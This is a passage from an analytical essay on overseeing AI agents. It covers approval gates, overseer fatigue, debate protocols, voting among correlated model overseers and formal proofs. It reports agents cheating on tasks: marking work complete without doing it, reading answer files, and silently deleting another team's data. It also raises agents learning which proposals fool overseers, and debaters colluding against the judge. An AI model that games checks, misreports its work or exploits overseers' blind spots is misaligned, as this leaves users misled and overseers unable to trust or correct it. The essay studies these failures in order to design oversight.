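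Participants who rated themselves as better programmers resolved more defects in this experiment. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company could reasonably require overseers to pass a programming exam, but even the advanced group failed to resolve 43 percent of the defects.

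Planted errors come closest to measuring attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests putting known errors into an agent's output and giving overseers a break or retraining when they miss one. A gate could reject approvals from anyone who missed the latest planted error. It would also have to prevent the planted actions from executing, whoever approves them.

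The results of such a test depend on the errors used. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 75 percent of the defects in one task and 8 percent in another, so a good score on one kind of error may be weak evidence of skill at finding other kinds. The effect of a warning may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group. Mitchell and colleagues add that planted errors and timing data are a form of workplace surveillance, and that overseers may learn to do well on the measure instead of on the job.

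The gate can also make overseers less reliable by asking them to approve too many actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Suppose, using Anthropic's percentages, that an overseer catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent afterwards, and that an agent takes 400 actions in a session, 10 of them dangerous. If the gate asks about the 40 most suspicious actions, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the overseer stops about 1.5 dangerous actions. If it asks about all 400, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, the overseer stops about 0.65. Yet only the second gate satisfies S1, because the first lets 360 actions through without approval.

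Making refusal easy probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. This is a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A console that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection encourages the same mistake.

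### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, notice anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and press the stop button.

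These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. They will never apply to many agents, because only systems in these two groups are high-risk.

Overseers must be "enabled" to do these things, so the requirement concerns what they are able to do. An auditor cannot tell from a log of 1,000 approvals out of 1,000 proposals whether the person approving them could have refused, and would have to examine the console, the training and the working conditions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that nothing clearly obliges it to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. They also doubt that anyone can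 follow an agent's behaviour in real time or reliably reverse its actions, though Article 14 seems to assume both.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. That is a better aim than a complete log, but the same difficulty arises with outcomes, because a protocol records them as events too.

### Tasks marked complete

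A company might require that every task the agent accepts eventually gets done:

□(accept(t) → ◇complete(t))

This is a liveness property, and a task counts as "complete" whenever the software records it as complete, whatever triggered the record. If the agent itself marks tasks as complete, it can satisfy the formula without doing any work.

Agents do cheat in this way, some much more than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Both models could satisfy the formula in every run, including those in which they cheated.

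A more accurate record of completion solves part of the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a system should check success against the observed state of the world rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. The gate could run the tests itself and record "complete" only if they pass. "No task is marked complete before its tests pass" is then a safety property that the gate can enforce.

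But an agent can pass a real check by doing something harmful. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check of the free space would have passed, because the deletion did free the space.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how far such checks can mislead. In 23 security puzzles, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, and submitting it counted as a pass. Across 22 models, the average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but the models solved only 26.1 percent of the puzzles without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated, for instance by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. The submitted text was correct either way, so telling the cases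 apart required auditing each of the 1,518 runs individually.

Designers can forbid each of these routes once they know about it. For example, "the agent never opens the answer file" is an ordinary safety property. A general ban on cheating is harder to write down because the event vocabulary doesn't include the evaluator's intent, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, identifies cheating on evaluations by the violation of that intent. This gap matters more outside tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that cheating could mislead users wherever success is hard to verify, and in those cases no one can write a good check.

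### Harm that builds up

Some harm comes from a series of steps that are each acceptable. Suppose an overseer routinely approves refunds of up to $100, and an agent makes 60 of them to the same customer in a month. No single refund is the bad event. If the company sets a limit of $2,000 per customer per month, the bad event is the refund that takes the total over the limit, and the gate can block it by keeping a running total. The limit is then a safety property, but it still permits a loss of $2,000, and a customer with ten accounts can take ten times as much.

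A monitor can never detect a violation of a limit on a long-run average. Suppose a bank wants at most 1 percent of its agent's loan refusals to be unjustified in the long run. After 500 unjustified refusals in a row, 49,500 justified ones would bring the rate back to 1 percent. No finite record violates the rule, so it is a liveness property. "At most 5 unjustified refusals in any 200" is a safety property, and a monitor could detect a violation provided someone can judge each refusal.

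Other gradual harms have no agreed measure. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs, since people who no longer do the work lose the ability to judge it. Every approval along the way may be correct, and if scrutiny did decline among the 400 code reviewers, the decline can't be traced to a single review. Any set of executions is a property, so a property that excludes this harm is logically possible. But someone would still have to decide which executions belong in the set, and the description "the overseers became too dependent on the agent" doesn't determine whether any particular log belongs.

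### Debate as a way to check a judgement

All these examples leave the judgement to a person or a test and prove something about the events around it. The best reply is to prove something about the judgement itself. Computer scientists have a model for this in interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Such a system has two guarantees:

- completeness: if a claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability;
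- soundness: if a claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it except with low probability.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this idea to human judges. Two AI systems take short turns arguing for opposite answers, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. Each system's goal is to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements.

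Chess shows why this could help a weak judge. A judge who wants to know whether White can force a win from some position has far too many lines of play to examine. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to follow a single game and check that the moves are legal. With perfect play on both sides, White wins that game exactly when White can force a win.

Irving and colleagues describe the gain from debate using computational complexity. Their judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one adviser gives this judge a written argument to check, the judge can settle questions in the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer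 scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption. Without it, a dishonest debater can win with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which the opponent knows there is a false step but can't feasibly find it. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime and supports this with a thousand smaller claims, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. A quick test can show the honest opponent that the number is not prime without finding a factor. The opponent then knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false, but would need an enormous computation to find out which. If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, the dishonest debater wins.

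### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the rules so that the honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Applied to the billing program that ignored refunds, a debate would go roughly as follows:

1. The prover claims that the program is correct and splits this into smaller claims, for example that it adds charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancelled items.
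2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one of them and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until what remains is small enough for the judge to check, such as whether a $20 charge and a $20 refund leave a total of zero.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. The trick no longer works because the prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it cannot pick out a range where this estimate is badly wrong.

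For this protocol, soundness means that if the prover has limited computing power, an estimator with comparable power can keep it from winning with a false claim. Completeness means that an honest prover can win with a true claim, but only if the claim has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small errors about the smaller claims cause only a small error about the main one. The argument about the ranges is unstable. Even if the number were prime, a dishonest estimator could answer 99.9 percent for every range, and a thousand such answers, if independent, would imply only a 37 percent chance that the number is prime.

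This condition matters for AI oversight because a claim such as "this program has no security hole" is often true only if thousands of separate pieces are all sound, so the obvious argument for it is unstable too. The completeness theorem does not cover the claim unless the prover finds a better argument.

The theorems also assume that the judge reliably answers the small questions at the end. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants produced a result that exposed the defect in 35 cases and misread it in 5 of them. A debate could have helped in many of the others by naming the right test, but in those five the participants already had the decisive evidence.

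### Experiments with debate

The 2025 result is theoretical, and most experiments have used simpler debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue over questions about a story that the judges could not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without a debate.

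Those judges lacked information that a genuine quotation supplied. When the judge lacks skill instead, the benefit is less clear. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models in place of human judges. Debate did better than advice from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer, but on these tasks the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone. An overseer who has to approve code is usually closer to the judge who lacks skill, because the code is available to read.

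### Completeness and soundness compared with safety and liveness

A gate could require the proposer to win a debate before any action executes. That requirement is a safety property with the same proof as S1. Soundness is a separate theorem about how often the winner of a debate is right, and it differs from a safety property in two ways.

A theorem about debate can allow some probability of error. Suppose agents make 10,000 proposals a day, 100 of them are harmful, and a harmful proposal wins its debate 5 percent of the time. An average of five harmful actions then execute every day without contradicting a theorem that allows this error rate. Just one would violate a safety property that forbade harmful actions, if the events in the formal model included whether an action was harmful.

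Soundness also depends on how well the honest side plays, whereas S1 holds for any agent. The debate theorem proves that a good estimator strategy exists and is computationally feasible, but not that training will produce a model that plays it. It also doesn't rule out that two models trained to compete will find it easier to cooperate against the judge.

A debate can only extend the judge's standards on small questions to larger ones. If the judge sees nothing wrong with paying suppliers three months late, two perfect debaters will lead the judge to approve late payments.

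## Does adding more overseers make the guarantee stronger?

A debate still leaves the decision to one judge, who may be careless, offline or working for an attacker. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers handle unreliable parts by running several and taking a vote. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends the same for AI systems, as a structural safeguard alongside other measures.

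Every theorem about voting assumes a fault model, which specifies how many members may fail and in what ways. The most cautious fault models allow Byzantine faults, where a faulty member may do anything, including telling one member "approve" and another "reject". The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

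### Why three members are too few

Lamport and colleagues proved that if members cannot sign their messages, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 members. Suppose an overseer sends an order to gates A and B, which then compare what they received. Honest gates must follow the same order, and if the overseer is honest, it must be the overseer's order. Consider two situations:

| Message | Overseer honest, B faulty | Overseer faulty, B honest |
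|---|---|---|
| Overseer to A | Stop | Stop |
| Overseer to B | Stop | Continue |
| B's report to A of its order | Continue | Continue |

Gate A receives the same messages in both situations. It has to stop when the overseer is honest, so it also stops when the overseer is faulty. By the same reasoning, an honest B that receives "continue" has to continue, since A might be the faulty one. A faulty overseer can therefore make two honest gates do different things.

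Adding a third gate solves the problem. Each gate reports the order it received to the other two and follows the majority of the three reports, counting its own. If the overseer is faulty, all three gates work correctly and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result. If one gate is faulty, each of the others still has two correct reports.

Signatures help because an overseer that signs two conflicting orders leaves proof of its dishonesty. With unforgeable signatures, honest overseers can agree no matter how many traitors there are, provided they can tell when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on delays. Dwork and colleagues showed that when delays are only eventually predictable, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 overseers, even with signatures.

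### Any two groups of three

Suppose four overseers vote on each proposal, and at most one is faulty. The gate cannot wait for all four, because the faulty one may never answer, so it acts on three matching votes. Any two groups of three share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members, at least one of whom is honest. An honest overseer never votes both ways on one proposal, so nobody can collect three approvals and three rejections for the same action.

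If f of n overseers are faulty, the protocol can count on only n − f votes. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, which again gives n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating two faulty overseers therefore requires seven overseers in total, and tolerating three requires ten.

Requiring three of four votes prevents contradictory decisions but does not ensure that the overseers reach a decision. If they split two against two, neither side has enough votes, and no protocol can guarantee an eventual decision without some assumption about timing or chance.

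### Agreement without truth

*On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) gives the standard definitions. Agreement means that correct members never decide on different values. Strong validity means that if all correct members propose the same value, they can decide only on that value.

Suppose four honest overseers read a forged invoice and all vote to pay it. Agreement and strong validity both hold when the protocol approves the payment. Strong validity even rules out the correct decision, because rejecting the payment would override a unanimous vote.

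Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that under majority voting, traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". That may be reasonable for generals with equally good information, but it does not apply to the invoice, which is forged even if half the overseers believe it is genuine.

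A stronger requirement is external validity, which *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) defines as deciding only on values that pass a test every member can compute. A gate could use it to require that a payment is under $10,000 and goes to a registered supplier. But no such test exists for whether a payment is legitimate. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers committees of models that estimate the answer instead. Every member of such a committee may follow the protocol, agree on the same invalid answer and still produce a well-formed certificate.

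Whether the theorem covers honest mistakes depends on what counts as a fault. If only departures from the protocol count, an overseer who follows the protocol but misjudges a proposal is not faulty, so the theorem does not cover mistakes. If wrong judgements also count, the theorem applies only while at most f overseers are wrong about the same proposal, and a good forgery could fool every overseer.

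### Independent mistakes and shared ones

Suppose each of five overseers misses a harmful action 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three miss the same one is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. If they always miss the same actions, the figure stays at 10 percent and the other four overseers add nothing. If half of each overseer's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, the majority misses about 5.1 percent. Hiring a hundred more overseers with that blind spot would not bring this below 5 percent.

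*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, all working from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

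The programs were good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). More than one student had made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

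Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports average failure rates of about 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three that vote. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the rate for groups would have been about 1 per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40.

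*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Among 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, at least two failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs used the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this same mistake, and it appeared in different programming languages.

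Majority voting among three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Language models as overseers

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend,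 so better overseers may make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

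k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6, which is 1 divided by the correlation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. On questions where at least 80 percent of those people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

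A vote can also discard a correct answer that a member found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Models can also fail to reach a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent was faulty or cared which number won, yet only 41.6 percent of runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. Most of the others ran out of time, which is a failure of liveness. Merely mentioning that some agents might be malicious reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

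The two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are far weaker than current ones. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found that prompted agents could fail to agree even when enough of them were honest, and that adding classical consensus filters restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. But an oversight protocol doesn't need language models to run the voting. The models can supply the votes while ordinary software, which engineers can verify, counts them.

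### What voting does protect against

With four overseers and a threshold of three, the gate can keep working when one overseer's computer crashes, and someone who steals one overseer's signing key cannot approve anything alone. The property "No action executes without three approvals of that action" has the same form and almost the same proof as S1, and it holds for any agent.

Voting also reduces uncorrelated mistakes, even when one overseer is compromised. If each honest overseer independently misses 10 percent of harmful actions, at least three of four approve a harmful action about 0.4 percent of the time. If an attacker controls one overseer and always approves, at least two of the other three must miss the action, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. This is still much lower than the 10 percent miss rate of a single honest overseer.

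The benefits of adding overseers depend on the overseers failing independently. If one administrator can reset all four overseers' signing keys, an attacker who steals that administrator's password can sign as all four. A hidden instruction that fools one overseer will probably fool the others if they are all copies of one model.

### Evidence for a chosen f

For crashes and stolen keys, an operator can look for anything whose failure would affect several overseers at once, such as a shared cloud provider, software library or administrator. If two of four overseers run in the same data centre, a power cut there can stop both, which breaks the assumption that at most one overseer is faulty (f = 1).

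For mistaken judgements, the operator can give all the overseers the same planted harmful actions and count how many miss each one. Average error rates are not enough, and neither are correlations between pairs. Suppose three overseers each miss 10 of 100 planted actions, and each pair has 2 misses in common. Both of these patterns fit:

| Pattern | Missed by exactly one | Missed by exactly two | Missed by all three | Majority vote misses | Veto by any overseer misses |
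|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 2 actions fool everyone | 24 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each pair has its own 2 actions | 18 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Letting any overseer veto an action works better in the second pattern, but it lets one faulty overseer block all work. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. That rate matters because when every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed together on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent.

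Some shared errors can be detected without planted actions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separately ask each model about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, and no answer key is needed to detect it. The method gives only a lower bound on shared error, because it cannot distinguish models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one from models that are right.

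Tests cannot support very strong claims about f. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. Oversight adds another difficulty because an agent can choose what it proposes. If it learns which actions fool three of the four overseers, it can propose them every time, however rare they were in the tests.

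### Making overseers differ

Using models from different companies is the obvious remedy, but the measured benefit is small. Gorbett and colleagues show that if two overseers miss harmful actions at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both miss the same action at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When models' judgements were read from their internal activations, the average correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. For two overseers that each miss 10 percent, the lower correlation would reduce shared misses from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. In the experiment, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8 percent for pairs within a family and 8.9 percent for pairs across families, but with another way of reading the activations it was slightly higher across families. This share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent for individual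 pairs, so testing the specific pair is far more useful than checking who made the models. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

Giving overseers different information may help more when the mistake comes from the evidence. Four models reading the same forged invoice have the same reason to be wrong, but an overseer who checks the supplier's own records does not. Giving them different incentives might help too. If a company judges every overseer by how quickly it processes payments, they all have a reason to approve doubtful ones. The company could instead reward one of them for finding faults. Neither idea has been tested as thoroughly as mixing model families. People tire, but they may also add more independence than another model would, since Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

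Overseers with different information will also disagree more often, even when all of them are honest. Lamport and colleagues avoided this by having every working processor use the same input, so they would all compute the same output. Four overseers could do the same by sharing their evidence before they vote. The one who checked the supplier's records could then warn the others about the forgery, but a compromised overseer could also mislead them all with a single false report.

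## Would cheaper proofs and richer models close the gaps?

Even overseers who share all their evidence can approve a harmful payment, and the proof of S1 (nothing executes without approval) does not cover what happens after the payment leaves the gate. Some researchers want proofs that cover more. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that powerful AI systems should have to prove that they meet human requirements, and that nothing else guarantees control.

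Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme for this with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

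### A proof about a water tank

Suppose an agent controls a pump that fills a pressurised tank. The tank may burst above 10 bar, so the specification is that the pressure never exceeds that limit. In the world model, the pressure rises by at most 0.4 bar a minute while the pump runs and does not rise while it is off, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 bar. Once a minute, the gate reads the sensor and lets the pump run for the next minute only if the reading is 9.4 bar or less.

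Like the proof of S1, this proof uses an invariant. If the reading is 9.4 bar or less, the true pressure is at most 9.5 bar, so a minute later it is at most 9.9 bar. If the reading is higher, the gate turns the pump off and the pressure does not rise. So a tank that starts at or below 10 bar never exceeds 10 bar, whatever the agent proposes.

Because this theorem is about a physical tank, it can now fail even if every step of its proof is correct. For example, the tank may burst if a blocked outlet makes the pressure rise by a whole bar in a minute.

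Dalrymple and colleagues allow each part to be weaker or stronger, and rank the options by how much protection they would give if they worked.

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
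| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

By their account, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The proof of S1 would score very well on two of these scales. It holds for any agent in any surroundings and fits on a page. But its specification is only at level 3, and it needs no world model because S1 is not a claim about the world. Replacing "pressure" with "harm" in the tank example would require a far more ambitious specification and a model that covers much more than the tank.

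### How much of the world can anyone model?

One near-term project that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, software can simply compare the letters in each order with the list. Proving that the machine makes nothing harmful is much harder, because the proof would need a model of what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterium.

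The proof must also describe the machine actually in use. A buyer cannot easily confirm that the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the hardware at all.

However, a model can set limits on what could happen without predicting what will, as the tank model does by limiting how fast the pressure can rise. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people the same way, by having the verifier check every behaviour the model allows them instead of forecasting what they will do. Engineers already have usable models of some controlled settings, such as aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit.

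They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the system only needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan that could cause harm.

The guarantee can also be a probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

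(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the tank model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute. The guarantee is then 99.86 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year. A 99 percent guarantee for a year would require a chance of error of about one in 50 million per minute. To support that figure by observation alone, with 95 percent confidence, engineers would have to watch the tank for about 300 years without seeing an exception.

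An agent that searches for plans may also find the situations where the model is wrong, and then an ε estimated from ordinary operation would be much too low. This matters more for an agent that can write programs and send messages than for a pump with two settings.

### What AI systems have proved about software

Proofs now take much less effort to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

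*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the clearest result about ordinary software. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the new proofs as 180 million lines. Earlier, people had spent 20 person-years verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel.

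The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports theorems that, for each of 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorems cover single-threaded programs and assume that the processor and operating system behave like the proofs' models of RISC-V and Linux.

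That is far more than testing could show, since the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits. But it is a much weaker claim than the one proved for seL4, that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification says. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it could pass. The 20 person-years and the 123 libraries are therefore figures for different kinds of work.

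In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) attempted something closer to seL4. Their AI agents proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of the library behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust.

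### Gaps that cheap proofs narrow

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified systems, most of them in the unverified code around the verified part. Teams left that code unverified largely because proofs took a lot of work. If an AI system can write the proofs, a company can extend them to the code that reads the gate's messages and saves its halted flag.

Proofs about machine code also remove the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish, including the standard C library. Such a proof about a Lean program would also have to cover the Lean runtime, where kirancodes.me reports a memory flaw.

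Trying to prove properties of machine code also reveals some resource limits. For example, an attempt to prove S1 for code with 32-bit proposal numbers would fail because those numbers eventually repeat.

Proofs that take less work are also easier to repeat. Cryspen's build settings skipped a lemma because checking it was slow. A team that can easily rerun everything after each change has less reason to skip lemmas, although 180 million lines of proof still take time to check. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, confirms it against the approved specification. The agents writing the proofs therefore cannot succeed by changing the specification.

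### Gaps that they leave

Someone still has to approve the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their company sells formal verification, but they support the claim with other researchers' results. When one team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store, Claude more or less reproduced the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Specifications written by leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the real code.

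Translations of mathematics go wrong in the same way. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5 percent of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. One of their examples starts from the deliberately false claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. An AI translator wrote the statement with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from that assumption. Similarly, a theorem that every proposal gets a decision would be valid but useless if it assumed that the overseer answers each proposal before it arrives, which is also impossible.

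Proofs that a program doesn't crash also leave out most of what its users care about. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's unwritten rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A gate that pays the same invoice twice has such a bug.

AI systems can help find missing requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them produce cases where two candidate specifications differ, so that people can choose between concrete outcomes. If proofs took little effort, a developer could also make thousands of deliberate changes to a gate and see which versions still pass. But a person has to judge the results, and reading 26,000 trusted lines is a lot of work even if nobody has to read the other 6.5 million.

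Making proofs easier to produce does not make their assumptions about the world more likely to hold. For example, no amount of additional Lean code would make an overseer answer a proposal or stop an outlet from blocking.

### Does undecidability rule out such proofs?

Some critics argue that proofs about powerful AI systems are impossible in principle. They often cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

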